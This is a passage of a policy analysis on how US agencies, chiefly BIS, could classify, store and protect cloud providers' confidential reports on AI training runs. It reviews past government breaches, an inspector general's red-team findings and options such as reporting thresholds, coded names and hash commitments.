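People often confuse classification with the government's other secrecy systems, the most relevant of which is controlled unclassified information. This is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to handle with set safeguards. President Obama created the system in 2010 to replace inconsistent agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". Officials need a lawful government purpose to see the information, but no clearance. The marking does not by itself exempt a record from FOIA, so BIS would still need one of the nine exemptions to withhold it. The report on Lab A would normally fall into this category, because the confidentiality laws already require BIS to protect it.

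The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to make energy. Such information is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official having to mark it, and remains so unless the government declassifies it. The government has argued that this applies even to information private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

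Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act, and only Congress could create a similar category for AI training. Such a law would cover Lab A's own files, which classification under the order probably cannot do. But Lab A might then need the government's permission to tell investors when its next model would be ready.

Patent secrecy orders also bind private owners. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret and can withhold the patent if an agency with defense responsibilities considers publication harmful. Orders last up to a year, and the office can renew them. The owner can claim compensation, but the classification order gives no such right to a company whose report BIS classifies. A cloud company that tried to patent a new way of wiring chips together could receive a secrecy order, but the Act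 would not cover a report on Lab A because the report is not an invention.

| System | What starts the protection | Does it bind the company's own files? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | An authorized official's decision | Probably not |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law, regulation or policy that calls for safeguards | No |
| Restricted Data | The subject of the information | Yes, according to the government |
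| Patent secrecy order | An order to a patent applicant | Yes, for the invention |

### What classification would gain and cost

Classification would do the most to restrict access inside government. To see classified information, a person must be found eligible, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know it. Agencies keep classified files on networks separate from their ordinary email. Officials can lose their access or their jobs for leaking classified information through negligence or on purpose, whereas section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act punishes only willful disclosure.

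Classification would also simplify a FOIA dispute. Exemption 1 covers records that an executive order authorizes agencies to keep secret for national defense or foreign policy and that are "in fact properly classified" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Exemption 1*). As with Exemption 3, BIS could skip the tests for business information, and the cloud company would not need to object. If Lab A later announced its dates, BIS could still withhold its own record, because courts generally hold that only an official government disclosure ends the protection. But the announcement would make the predicted damage less believable.

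BIS could classify the report even after the law firm asked for it. The order allows this if the government has not already released the information, but officials must decide document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or the senior official in charge of classification must take part or direct the work.

Classification would first burden the company that filed the report. Suppose BIS misreads the number format and thinks the company's cluster holds 100,000 chips when it holds about 50,500. If BIS's analysis is classified, the engineer who could spot the mistake may not be allowed to see it. BIS's follow-up questions might also be classified, and the company would then need cleared staff, and perhaps a secure room, to answer them. Amazon and Microsoft already do classified work for the government, so they could manage this more easily than a small provider.

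Classifying a report would also mean fewer officials could use it, which matters most for the monthly shipment reports. An inspector checking a crate of servers at a port needs the buyer's name and the quantity immediately, on an ordinary computer. Prosecutors who wanted to use a classified report against a smuggler would have to follow special court procedures for classified evidence or find other proof.

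Classification would also slow sharing with other countries. The order allows an agency to pass another agency's classified information to a foreign government under a statute or directive, on the president's instructions, or with the originating agency's consent. If BIS wanted Malaysian officials to check whether a server was still in its rack, it would have to clear the release or write an unclassified version. For the five countries in the November 2026 rule, that would delay the checks the reports are meant to prompt.

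Finally, the public would find it harder to learn whether the reports were useful. BIS could still publish unclassified totals, but outsiders could not check them against the records.

### What Executive Order 14409 kept secret

President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2 June 2026) applies to AI models rather than clusters, but it shows how the current administration separates government secrets from company secrets. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

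Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order makes this access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The government classified its test, which it plainly owns, but did not classify the developer's model, leaving its protection to negotiated terms. BIS could treat compute-provider reports the same way, classifying its map and keeping companies' filings as controlled unclassified information.

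The administration finished the framework containing those terms by the August deadline but did not publish it. Most public information about the terms comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials would restrict which employees could use a model during the review, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. Those measures address insider risk and cybersecurity, and an agency could apply all of them to the report on Lab A without classifying it. The Axios account gives no detail on how officials would protect intellectual property, how long they could keep what they learned, or what would happen to someone who broke the nondisclosure terms, all of which a company would want to know before trusting the government with its secrets.

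The framework's own status is confusing. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the June order classified the benchmarking process but did not designate the framework as classified. A White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing BIS and three other defendants for the framework under FOIA, and explains its case in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

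On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). For the seven-page framework it cited Exemption 1, Exemption 3 and Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice. Exemption 1 covers only classified information, so the government must now regard at least part of the framework as classified. If an official classified it after Protect Democracy's request of 7 August, the rule on late classification would have required a senior official's involvement. A judge could ask when the framework was classified and what damage the official expected from its release. The expected damage would be harder to explain because companies had already gone through the framework with White House staff on 4 August.

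The secrecy may also discourage the companies the framework is supposed to attract. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining. Companies could not opt out of a compulsory report, but those that could not see the terms would have more reason to give BIS as little as possible.

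Classifying the test itself makes sense because secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But Hickok also warns that developers without clearances may not learn how their own models scored, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Similarly, a cloud company might face new security demands because of a classified map of clusters without being able to find out what was on it.

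Government work can also escape public scrutiny without being classified. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. To add outside checks without publishing the secrets, it recommends using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. BIS could ask the same centers to check its map of clusters, but that would put another copy of the map outside the agency.

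## How secure the agencies that hold the reports are

The confidentiality laws bind officials, and the FOIA exemptions let agencies refuse requests for the reports, but neither stops a hacker from breaking into an agency's network. In the United States, BIS matters most. It would have received companies' filings under the 2024 proposal and now collects the monthly shipment reports.

The proposal in the Federal Register would have companies email notices that BIS itself considered "extremely sensitive". BIS would specify the format of their more detailed answers later, in instructions to each company, so commenters could not judge how safe those answers would be. When the proposal was published, the Commerce Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had been evaluating BIS's defenses for about four months.

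### The inspector general's test

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published the results of its evaluation on 11 June 2025 in *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks*. The evaluation ran from May 2024 to April 2025. The testers worked remotely and arranged the exercise with a few trusted people in BIS and the department.

The testers started from inside BIS's networks, assuming that a hacker had already got in or that an employee had turned against the agency. The test therefore measured what BIS would do about someone already inside, not how hard it is to break in. On three networks, which the published version calls A, B and C, they copied the methods of known attackers. They hid malicious software, gave themselves ways to return, guessed passwords, moved from one network to another and sent data out.

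On Network A, BIS did not detect the testers, even when they tried to set off alarms. None of the computers they checked there ran the monitoring software that BIS's own security plan required. BIS staff wrongly believed that the department was providing it. Networks B and C had the software, but staff waited for alerts instead of looking for intruders themselves. BIS responded only about nine days into the attack, after the testers deliberately did something they expected to trigger an alert.

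The testers took more than 100,000 fake records out of the three networks, some by email. The records were made to look like Social Security numbers, birth dates, passport numbers and business information. BIS had no tool to detect such data leaving and learned of the theft four days later, when it reviewed the incident. For comparison, 15 companies filing quarterly under the 2024 proposal would have sent BIS 60 notices a year.

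BIS also struggled to remove the testers once it knew about them. It disabled the account they were using but not the administrator account that went with it. It blocked one of their internet addresses on Network B but not on Networks A and C. Even after it disabled every administrator account it suspected, the testers were still connected. When BIS did lock them out, they phoned the help desk, which gave them an administrator's name and password without checking who they were. The same password worked on many other machines.

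The testers found 20 files in which staff had stored about 120 sets of login details in plain text, for federal systems and sensitive personal accounts. Three employees had saved their logins for a classified system on an unclassified network, two of them in full. Those accounts were inactive or their passwords had expired, and the department judged the risk low. The testers also guessed the passwords of 847 of the 6,638 accounts on the three networks, or 13 percent. Of those accounts, 814 still had the standard password that the help desk gave to everyone.

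For compute-provider reports, the most worrying finding concerns the software on Network B that BIS uses to process export license applications. Officials should be able to open only the cases assigned to them, but the testers observed a user who could open another office's files, and BIS's managers confirmed that the software cannot restrict access. Anyone with a stolen account, or any dishonest official with access, could therefore read everything in it. The license applications that the November 2026 rule requires for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries probably pass through the same software, unless BIS has replaced it. BIS does not appear to have said where it keeps the monthly shipment reports.

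### What BIS has fixed

The inspector general made 13 recommendations, and BIS agreed with all of them. Four are meant to help BIS notice and stop intruders: putting monitoring software on Network A, searching for hidden attackers, writing detailed response procedures and keeping sensitive data from leaving. Another four concern the networks themselves, and include closing the paths between them and checking that each user can see only what the job requires. The remaining five concern passwords, and include regular searches for ones staff have saved in plain text and an identity check at the help desk.

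According to FedScoop's *Watchdog*, BIS wrote to the inspector general on 15 May 2025 that it had already acted on some of these points, including scanning for plain-text passwords and generating stronger ones, and that it planned to address the rest. Its managers had also begun correcting the faulty network settings. Neither BIS nor the inspector general seems to have published anything since on whether the work is finished.

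Eighteen months passed between the inspector general's findings and the first monthly shipment reports, enough time to install monitoring software and replace a default password. Fixing the license application system may have taken longer. The inspector general told BIS to review every user's access, but a review achieves little if the software cannot restrict access accordingly.

Other parts of the Commerce Department had security weaknesses like those at BIS. An earlier evaluation by the department's Office of Inspector General, *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program*, found that the secretary's own office had set up its security tools badly and mishandled a simulated attack. Between August 2021 and March 2022, a team of testers took control of critical Census Bureau systems undetected and reached employees' personal information, according to MeriTalk's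 *Census Bureau Comes Up Short Against Red Team Attack*. They succeeded even though the bureau is bound by some of the strictest confidentiality laws in the government.

### Breaches of systems that held company data

Real intruders have got into several government systems that hold information from companies. Some of that information closely resembles what a compute-provider report contains.

The clearest commercial harm followed a breach at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Listed companies file their accounts through its EDGAR system, and in 2016 some put real earnings figures into test filings. Hackers broke in and copied those filings. According to federal prosecutors, one company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. on 19 May 2016, and the hackers had it six minutes later. Before 4 p.m. a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's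 shares. At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings, and the trader sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the filings. In January 2019 it charged a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, and a group of traders in the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It alleged that they traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. Investors on the other side of those trades bore most of the loss, and no one has measured much loss to the companies that filed. Lab A's training dates could be similarly valuable if a listed company's share price depended on the lab's next model, though a trader would have to wait months for the release, rather than minutes for an earnings announcement.

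In July 2023 it became public that hackers based in China had broken into Commerce Department email accounts, including the secretary's and BIS's, according to the department's Office of Inspector General. They got in with a digital key stolen from Microsoft, which ran the email service. Officials have not published a list of what the hackers read at Commerce, and nobody has publicly shown that the breach harmed a company. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies send their notices about large clusters to a Commerce Department email address.

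The closest match for the security measures in the report on Lab A is the information that high-risk chemical plants submitted through a portal run by CISA, the civilian cyberdefense agency. The submissions included lists of the dangerous chemicals the plants held, assessments of their own weak points and site security plans. Hackers reached the portal in January 2024. CISA said that it had encrypted the information and had found no evidence that anyone copied it out, but it warned companies that access was possible. It did not name the intruders, and no attack on a plant has been publicly linked to the breach. The law behind the chemical program had expired in July 2023, but CISA still held the files when the hackers got in. BIS may also still hold the answers to its 2024 survey, though the order behind that survey is no longer in force.

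In December 2024 the Treasury Department told Congress that Chinese state-backed hackers had reached staff computers and unclassified documents through a contractor's remote-support service. News organizations reported that the hackers targeted the office that administers sanctions, which holds companies' license applications and evidence against suspected violators. Bloomberg reported that they reached more than 3,000 files, including material on the government's reviews of foreign investments, for which companies submit confidential details of their deals. China denied involvement. American prosecutors later charged 12 Chinese nationals over hacking that included the Treasury intrusion (ThreatRoundup, *FinCEN Pulls Systems Offline After Hackers Get In*, 2026). Nobody has publicly shown that a company lost business because of the intrusion.

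### Canada's export permits

The breach most like a theft of BIS's monthly shipment reports was of New Export Controls Online, the web portal where Canadian companies apply for permits to export military and strategic goods. Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, learned of the intrusion on 25 November 2026, took the portal offline, restored it on 28 November and announced the breach on 30 November. The breach involved about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organizations, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026).

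Companies filed more than 5,700 permit applications through the portal in 2025, nearly 3,500 of them for munitions, according to Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*. Al Vigier, chief executive of Caseway, an AI company with military contracts, told CTV News that an application shows what a company exports, who buys it, who will ultimately use it and where it is going. He said that for a defense company, this amounts to its product line and customer list in one place (interview in HeadTopics' *Canada contained AI-enabled cyberattack on NEXCOL export portal, 4,600 affected*). A monthly shipment report to BIS contains almost the same facts about chips.

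The government has not blamed anyone. Christian Leuprecht, a defense expert at the Royal Military College of Canada, suspects a state that wanted to learn which Canadian firms make advanced equipment, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Defense Export System Targeted by AI Cyberattack*. Many of those firms are small specialists in fields such as underwater surveillance. The head of a robotics company told CTV News that Russia was responsible but cited only Canada's support for Ukraine as evidence.

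It is also unclear what the intruders took. Engadget wrote that hackers had obtained the files, and CTV News that they had stolen data from 4,600 parties. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents* pointed out that the foreign minister did not say in the 1 December update whether anyone had copied information out of the system. Prime Minister Mark Carney said only that there was "some data compromised", according to WPXI's *Carney says data compromised in Canadian cyberattack*.

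So far, the harm from the intrusion is only predicted. Vigier expects fake emails that quote a company's real application number and customer, which an employee would be likely to open. Leuprecht raised the possibility that the intruders had altered permit records, which would force officials to recheck them and could delay deliveries to allies. A smuggler could also alter records at BIS, changing the quantity or end user in a shipment report to hide a diverted server without stealing any data.

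In October 2025, Canada's auditor general, Karen Hogan, concluded that the government had tools to protect its networks but warned of important gaps in its monitoring and in its response to attacks in progress (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Gaps exist in the federal government’s approach*, 2025). Four months earlier, the U.S. Commerce Department's inspector general had found similar problems at BIS.

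### Reports on someone else's customers

A cloud company that reports on Lab A is in a similar position to a bank that reports a customer's suspicious payments. In the United States, banks send those reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which announced in November 2026 that an intruder had accessed a limited part of its systems. FinCEN has not disclosed how the intruder got in or whether any data was taken or altered, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. It took some systems offline and extended banks' filing deadlines. *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty* (Markovic, 2026) places the intrusion in a series of federal breaches.

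Natalie Edwards, a senior FinCEN official, leaked some of the reports that banks had filed with the agency to a BuzzFeed News journalist, and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and partner outlets published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked reports. Shares in HSBC, one of the banks named, fell to their lowest in 25 years when trading opened, though news that China might penalize the bank came out at about the same time. Federal law makes it a crime to leak these reports, and a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one. If an official leaked a report on Lab A, the cloud company that filed it could likewise have to explain to investors what it had told the government.

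Two leaks this fall exposed data about officials rather than companies. In September the hacking group ShinyHunters disclosed that it had stolen personal data on FBI employees, including the assignments of people who work against Chinese and Russian intelligence, according to Gulf News' *FBI data breach puts agents and families at risk*. In October a website published contact details and job titles for more than 40,000 Homeland Security employees, according to The Korea Times' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees*. Such data could help a spy seeking a compute-provider report choose which official to bribe, threaten or impersonate.

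| Breach | What intruders took | Who officials blamed | Harm shown in public | Closest match in compute reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's EDGAR, 2016 | Unpublished earnings | A Ukrainian hacker and a group of traders | At least $4.1 million in illegal profits | Training dates before a release |
| Commerce email, 2023 | Emails, contents unpublished | Hackers based in China | None to companies | Notices emailed to BIS |
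| CISA's chemical portal, January 2024 | Nothing, as far as CISA could tell | Nobody | None | Security measures |
| Treasury, December 2024 | Unclassified documents | Chinese state-backed hackers | None to companies | License and enforcement files |
| Canada's export permits, November 2026 | Unclear; 125,000 documents affected | Nobody | None so far | Monthly shipment reports |
| FinCEN, November 2026 | Unknown | Nobody | None so far | A report on a provider's customer |

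### Whether the same would happen to compute-provider reports

The breached systems in the table all appear to have been unclassified, as do those in other recent intrusions. *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a breach of a network on which Homeland Security and private companies share sensitive but unclassified information. Hackers who got into the Air Force's cloud platform early in 2026 did not reach classified systems, according to a person familiar with the incident cited in *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (Associated Press, 2026). Compute-provider reports would normally be controlled unclassified information, so they would be stored on the kind of network that intruders have been breaching.

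Part of this pattern may reflect what governments choose to announce. The SEC and Global Affairs Canada had outsiders to notify, but an agency that found a spy on a classified network would have fewer people to tell and good reasons to keep the discovery secret.

The list of breaches also doesn't show how likely the next one is, because it leaves out the far larger number of systems that hold business secrets and have never had a known intrusion. What happened at BIS is more direct evidence. Hackers got into its email in 2023, and testers later stayed on its networks for nine days unnoticed. A capable foreign intelligence service that got into BIS in 2024 could probably have taken companies' survey answers from any network like the ones tested. Whether it could do so today depends on repairs that BIS has not described.

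Commercial harm is harder to establish. Only the EDGAR thieves demonstrably made money, and their information lost its value within hours, so their trades left a visible pattern. A foreign intelligence service that read the Treasury's files would not trade on them. If it used a stolen report to help a Chinese cloud company win a customer, the American company might never learn why it lost the contract. Companies also have little to gain from publicizing their losses. The lack of public evidence of harm is therefore only mildly reassuring, and for the two breaches of November 2026 it means almost nothing yet.

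Much of what a stolen report said about the largest sites would already be public, so a theft would probably do more damage to a start-up in a small, unmarked building than to Anthropic.

### AI-enabled attacks

Canadian officials say the intrusions into their networks, which led them to the permit breach, were carried out by attackers with "AI-enabled tools", but they have not explained how they know. A European Commission spokesperson called an attack detected on 22 October an "AI-generated cybercampaign", according to Daily Sabah's *EU confirms it was targeted in cyberattack through use of AI tools*. The Commission took several applications offline and declined to say whom it suspected. Politico reported that the attackers might have reached large amounts of personal data. There is no public sign that the attackers reached the AI Office, the part of the Commission that can ask developers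 how much compute they used for training.

AI seems to be changing the speed and number of attacks more than the methods. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports the view of Canada's cybersecurity center that attackers use AI to find and exploit familiar weaknesses faster and to repeat an attack across many targets. In a June statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) also said that AI helps attackers combine several weaknesses into one attack and lets less skilled people carry out sophisticated ones.

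Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, supply technology or sell insurance, and many reported 30 to 100 percent more breach activity than a year earlier, according to BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. One of them, Sygnia, counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier. These firms sell help with breaches, and they counted their own clients' cases. Even so, the choice of respondents is unlikely to explain such a steep rise at so many firms.

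The insurer QBE estimates that attackers can now go from getting into a system to exploiting it within 30 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes in 2021. This matters most to agencies whose staff would otherwise have caught the intruder in time. It made little difference to BIS in 2024, which took nine days to notice the inspector general's testers, and then only after a deliberate provocation.

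More and cheaper attacks could still raise the risk for BIS. A file on chip shipments used to be worth stealing only for a few governments. If AI makes intrusions cheap enough, a smuggler or a group looking for something to sell could also try. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws, but Carney warned that fixing them quickly often forces services offline for a time, and experts blamed rushed patches for an hours-long halt to American flights in November.

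### Whether companies' own systems are safer

Commercially sensitive information may be at risk even before companies give it to the government, though those that object to reporting sometimes assume otherwise. Large cloud companies employ many more security specialists than BIS and would probably have caught the inspector general's testers sooner. But their weaknesses are less visible, because no watchdog publishes tests of their networks as the inspector general did for BIS.

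Some of the government's breaches began at companies. The intruders who read Commerce's email in 2023 used a stolen key from Microsoft, one of the largest compute providers, and a federal review board concluded the next year that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The Treasury intrusion went through a contractor. Microsoft also disclosed in January 2024 that Russian state-backed hackers had read some of its senior leaders' email. A company that emailed a report to BIS would have had to trust both the agency and whichever company ran the agency's email.

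Thefts of unpublished earnings news for stock trading allow a rough comparison between the SEC and private newswires, which companies use to announce their results. Before the EDGAR breach, Ieremenko and other hackers had stolen more than 100,000 unpublished press releases from the newswires. The SEC put the profits from that scheme at more than $100 million over about five years. The EDGAR scheme brought in at least $4.1 million over a few months in 2016. The newswires lost far more earnings announcements than the SEC did, though they also held more of them and for longer.

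A compute provider suffered a breach in the same month as Global Affairs Canada. Bell Canada, a telecom company that has been building AI data centers, confirmed on 17 November 2026 that what it called an "agentic threat actor" had entered its internal systems, according to National Herald's *Cyber breach affects 125,000 documents on Canada’s export permit system*. The intruder exposed customers' contact details, account numbers and service tickets. No one has said that the breach concerned AI training, but a cloud company keeps Lab A's booking in the same sort of customer records.

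When a company files a report, it keeps its own records and the government gains a copy, so a thief has two places to look. As an invented example, suppose the cloud company has a 2 percent chance in any year of losing its record of Lab A's booking, and BIS has a 5 percent chance of losing the report. If the two risks are independent, filing raises the chance that at least one copy gets out from 2 percent to about 7 percent. If the two figures were swapped, filing would raise it only from 5 percent to about 7 percent. Filing therefore adds the most risk for the companies that protect their records best.

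The independence assumption is generous to BIS, because the agency's email and the company's records may depend on the same software or cloud. Reporting may also create a new document. Different teams at a cloud company normally hold its guard rota, network design and rules for handling model weights. An honest answer to BIS's 2024 questions would have put all of these in one document, and the company would probably have kept a copy.

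The agency's copy is more dangerous than any one company's because it holds many companies' reports together. A thief would have to break into 15 cloud companies to learn what they all know about their customers, but a single intrusion at BIS could yield every report. The Canadian intruders got into one portal and reached records on about 4,600 people and organizations, most of which had probably never been breached themselves.

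## Ways to collect less and store it more safely

BIS could limit the damage from a breach by collecting fewer or less detailed reports, leaving the details with the companies, or moving the reports to systems that are harder to reach. Each option has a drawback for the government, which would often lose the ability to compare companies or to learn about a training run before it starts.

### Thresholds and bands

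A reporting threshold exempts small companies, which a leaked report would expose the most.

In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, proposed raising the threshold for Form PF, a confidential filing that advisers to hedge funds, private equity funds and other private funds have made to the SEC since 2012. Advisers must file if they manage at least $150 million in such funds, and the proposal would raise that to $1 billion. The change would remove about 43 percent of filers but only 2 percent of the assets that the filings cover, according to Mondaq's *SEC, CFTC Propose Streamlined Form PF*. The Investment Adviser Association, which represents the filers, supports it. In August the agencies were still considering the proposal, and they postponed an earlier expansion of the form until July 2027, according to the National Law Review's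 *SEC and CFTC Further Extend Compliance Date for 2024 Form PF Amendments*.

Computing power may be just as concentrated, so BIS could probably raise its threshold and still see most of the country's large clusters. But a small training run can produce a dangerous model, whereas a small fund is unlikely to threaten the financial system. In its 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS planned a separate survey for one such case, models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

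Companies can also stay below a threshold on purpose. A foreign developer could rent from two American cloud companies whose clusters each fell just short of 10^20 operations per second. Under the 2024 proposal, neither cloud company would have had to report its cluster, and the developer might not have had to report its run because the proposal applied to US persons.

Bands hide the exact size of what a company reports. In the invented report, the cloud company could tick a box for clusters between 10^20 and 3.2 × 10^20 operations per second. A rival who stole the report and again assumed 35 percent of peak speed for 90 days would put Lab A's run between 2.7 × 10^26 and 8.6 × 10^26 operations. The estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26, falls inside that range, so the rival could no longer tell whether Lab A was trying to overtake it. If the report gave only the quarters in which the run would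 start and end, the rival would know even less, since a run from the second quarter to the third could last anywhere from two days to six months.

BIS would be just as uncertain as the rival. The provider could also grow from about 50,500 H100s to about 160,000 without leaving its band, so BIS could not check the cluster against records of chip shipments. Bands would therefore not suit the monthly shipment reports, which BIS needs to find missing chips.

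### Coded names and deletion dates

The cloud company could write "Customer 17" in the report instead of Lab A's name, and a separate office could keep the list of names and codes on its own network. A thief would then have to break into both networks to link the report to Lab A.

Even if a code replaces Lab A's name, the rest of the report may identify it. For example, if a thief reads that Customer 17 will train a model until late August, and Lab A announces in October that it finished training in August, the thief can make a good guess that Customer 17 is Lab A. If Lab A keeps the same code, the thief can then identify every other report about it.

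BIS would also have to decide who assigns the codes. If each provider made up its own, BIS could not tell that one provider's Customer 17 was another's Customer 4, so it could not add up Lab A's compute. If the office that keeps the list of names gave Lab A the same code for all providers, BIS could add up the reports, but so could an intruder. Changing the codes every year would limit how much an intruder could learn by correctly guessing whose code it was. The office could also check new names against the government's trade blacklist, so analysts would seldom need to see the names.

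Deletion dates limit how many years of reports a thief can take. BIS could erase the customer's name and the training dates soon after Lab A released its model, when they would have little commercial value left. The description of the site's defenses would need a different rule, such as deletion once the provider submitted an updated one. Deletion would also remove the history BIS needs to spot trends, and possibly evidence for a later investigation.

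Deleting reports is also difficult, because backups and copies at other agencies would have to be deleted too. Federal agencies generally need the National Archives to approve a schedule before they destroy records, and a pending FOIA request or lawsuit can stop them from doing so.

The 2024 proposal did not mention coded names or deletion dates. Companies that had fully answered the January 2024 survey would have had to report only additions and changes, so BIS would have needed to keep the original answers to interpret the updates.

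### Keeping the details somewhere else

BIS could have asked for much less information and inspected the rest. As the Federal Register notice explains, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. While the Act remains in force, BIS could require only a brief notice before a large run and order the cloud company to keep the details for a fixed period. An official who wanted to know more would read the records at the company's office.

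Leaving the records with each provider prevents a thief from getting every company's details in one intrusion. But the government would have to visit each company to compare the records, and a company under suspicion could stall, lose its files or rewrite them. A rival could also still demand the provider's copy in a lawsuit.

A third party could also hold the reports. Advisers file Form PF through a system that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers, runs under contract with the SEC. But FINRA sends the data straight to the SEC, which keeps it on its own systems, according to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026). The arrangement saved the SEC from building a new filing system, but it means two organizations hold the data.

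A custodian would protect compute-provider reports better if it sent BIS answers to specific questions instead of copies. BIS might ask which sites were expected to host a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months, and the custodian would send back a list. An intruder at BIS would find only the answers to past questions. But BIS could not browse the reports for patterns it had not thought to ask about, and the custodian would become the obvious target for attackers. FOIA would probably still apply, since it covers records that a contractor manages for an agency.

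If BIS does keep full reports, it could at least move them out of email. Two trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked for something safer. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password too, because an intruder in the mailbox gets both.

A safer system would start with a web portal that accepted uploads but could not display them again. Staff would move each file to a network with no connection to the internet or to BIS's ordinary computers. Officials would read the files in one room, without their phones, and take out only notes that a colleague had checked. Courts use a similar arrangement in software disputes, where the other side's experts read source code on a standalone computer.

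The portal alone would not be enough, as Canada's export-permit breach showed. The isolated network provides the more important protection because an intruder who stole an official's password could not use it from outside. The network would not stop a dishonest official from memorizing and leaking a name and a date. It would also be slow, which BIS could tolerate for a quarterly notice about a large cluster but not for a shipment report that an inspector needs at a port.

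The SEC relies more on rules about who can see and use Form PF data. Only authorized staff can open it, and they may share it only with colleagues who need it for their work. A committee of senior staff oversees access and security. The SEC shares the data with the Federal Reserve, the derivatives regulator and a Treasury research office under agreements on confidentiality and use. These rules don't prevent the SEC from using the data against the companies that file it, and its staff use Form PF to choose which advisers to examine and investigate.

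### What published totals give away

Governments often publish totals to inform the public without revealing any one company's figures. This works for Form PF because SEC staff add up filings from about 4,000 advisers, round the results and usually publish them after a delay of at least six months. BIS expected at most 15 companies to file under its 2024 proposal, so totals could reveal more about each one.

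If BIS publishes a total for two large providers, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. Adding 13 small companies to the total gives only limited protection. Suppose one large provider has 8 × 10^21 operations per second, its rival has 9 × 10^21 and the small companies have 3 × 10^21 between them, so BIS publishes a total of 2 × 10^22. The first provider subtracts its own figure and learns that its rival and the small companies have 1.2 × 10^22 between them. If public estimates put the small companies at 3 × 10^21 and are right to within a factor of 1.4, the small companies have between 2.1 and 4.2 × 10^21. The rival must then have between 7.8 and 9.9 × 10^21, and more accurate public estimates would narrow that range.

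Statistical agencies deal with this by leaving out sensitive figures, but readers can sometimes work those out too. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* for the first quarter of 2025 counts the funds whose advisers manage similar accounts alongside them. The total is 1,567, and the five fund types shown add up to 1,555. The SEC replaced the figures for the other two types, liquidity funds and securitized asset funds, with asterisks, but together they must add up to 12. If it had hidden only one figure, readers could have found it by subtraction. With 15 companies, BIS would have to hide so many figures that it would have little left to publish.

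Delaying publication is more useful. If BIS waited six months, a total covering Lab A's summer run would come out the following year, probably after Lab A had released the model. BIS could also publish a single rounded figure once a year, but the public would then learn little more than research groups already estimate.

Hiding figures in a published table also fails if the agency's software has a fault. A software update at the SEC exposed masked fields in another set of fund reports, the Form N-PORT reports filed between February and May 2025.

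### Filing a fingerprint of the record

If the cloud company keeps the record, BIS needs to know that nobody has changed it before an inspector arrives. A cryptographic commitment solves this. The company runs the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint. Anyone with the file can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same fingerprint.

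In the invented case, the cloud company would proceed as follows:

1. Before the run begins, it writes down that Lab A will use the cluster from 1 June to 29 August, together with the other details.
2. It computes the fingerprint, sends only that to BIS and keeps the record.
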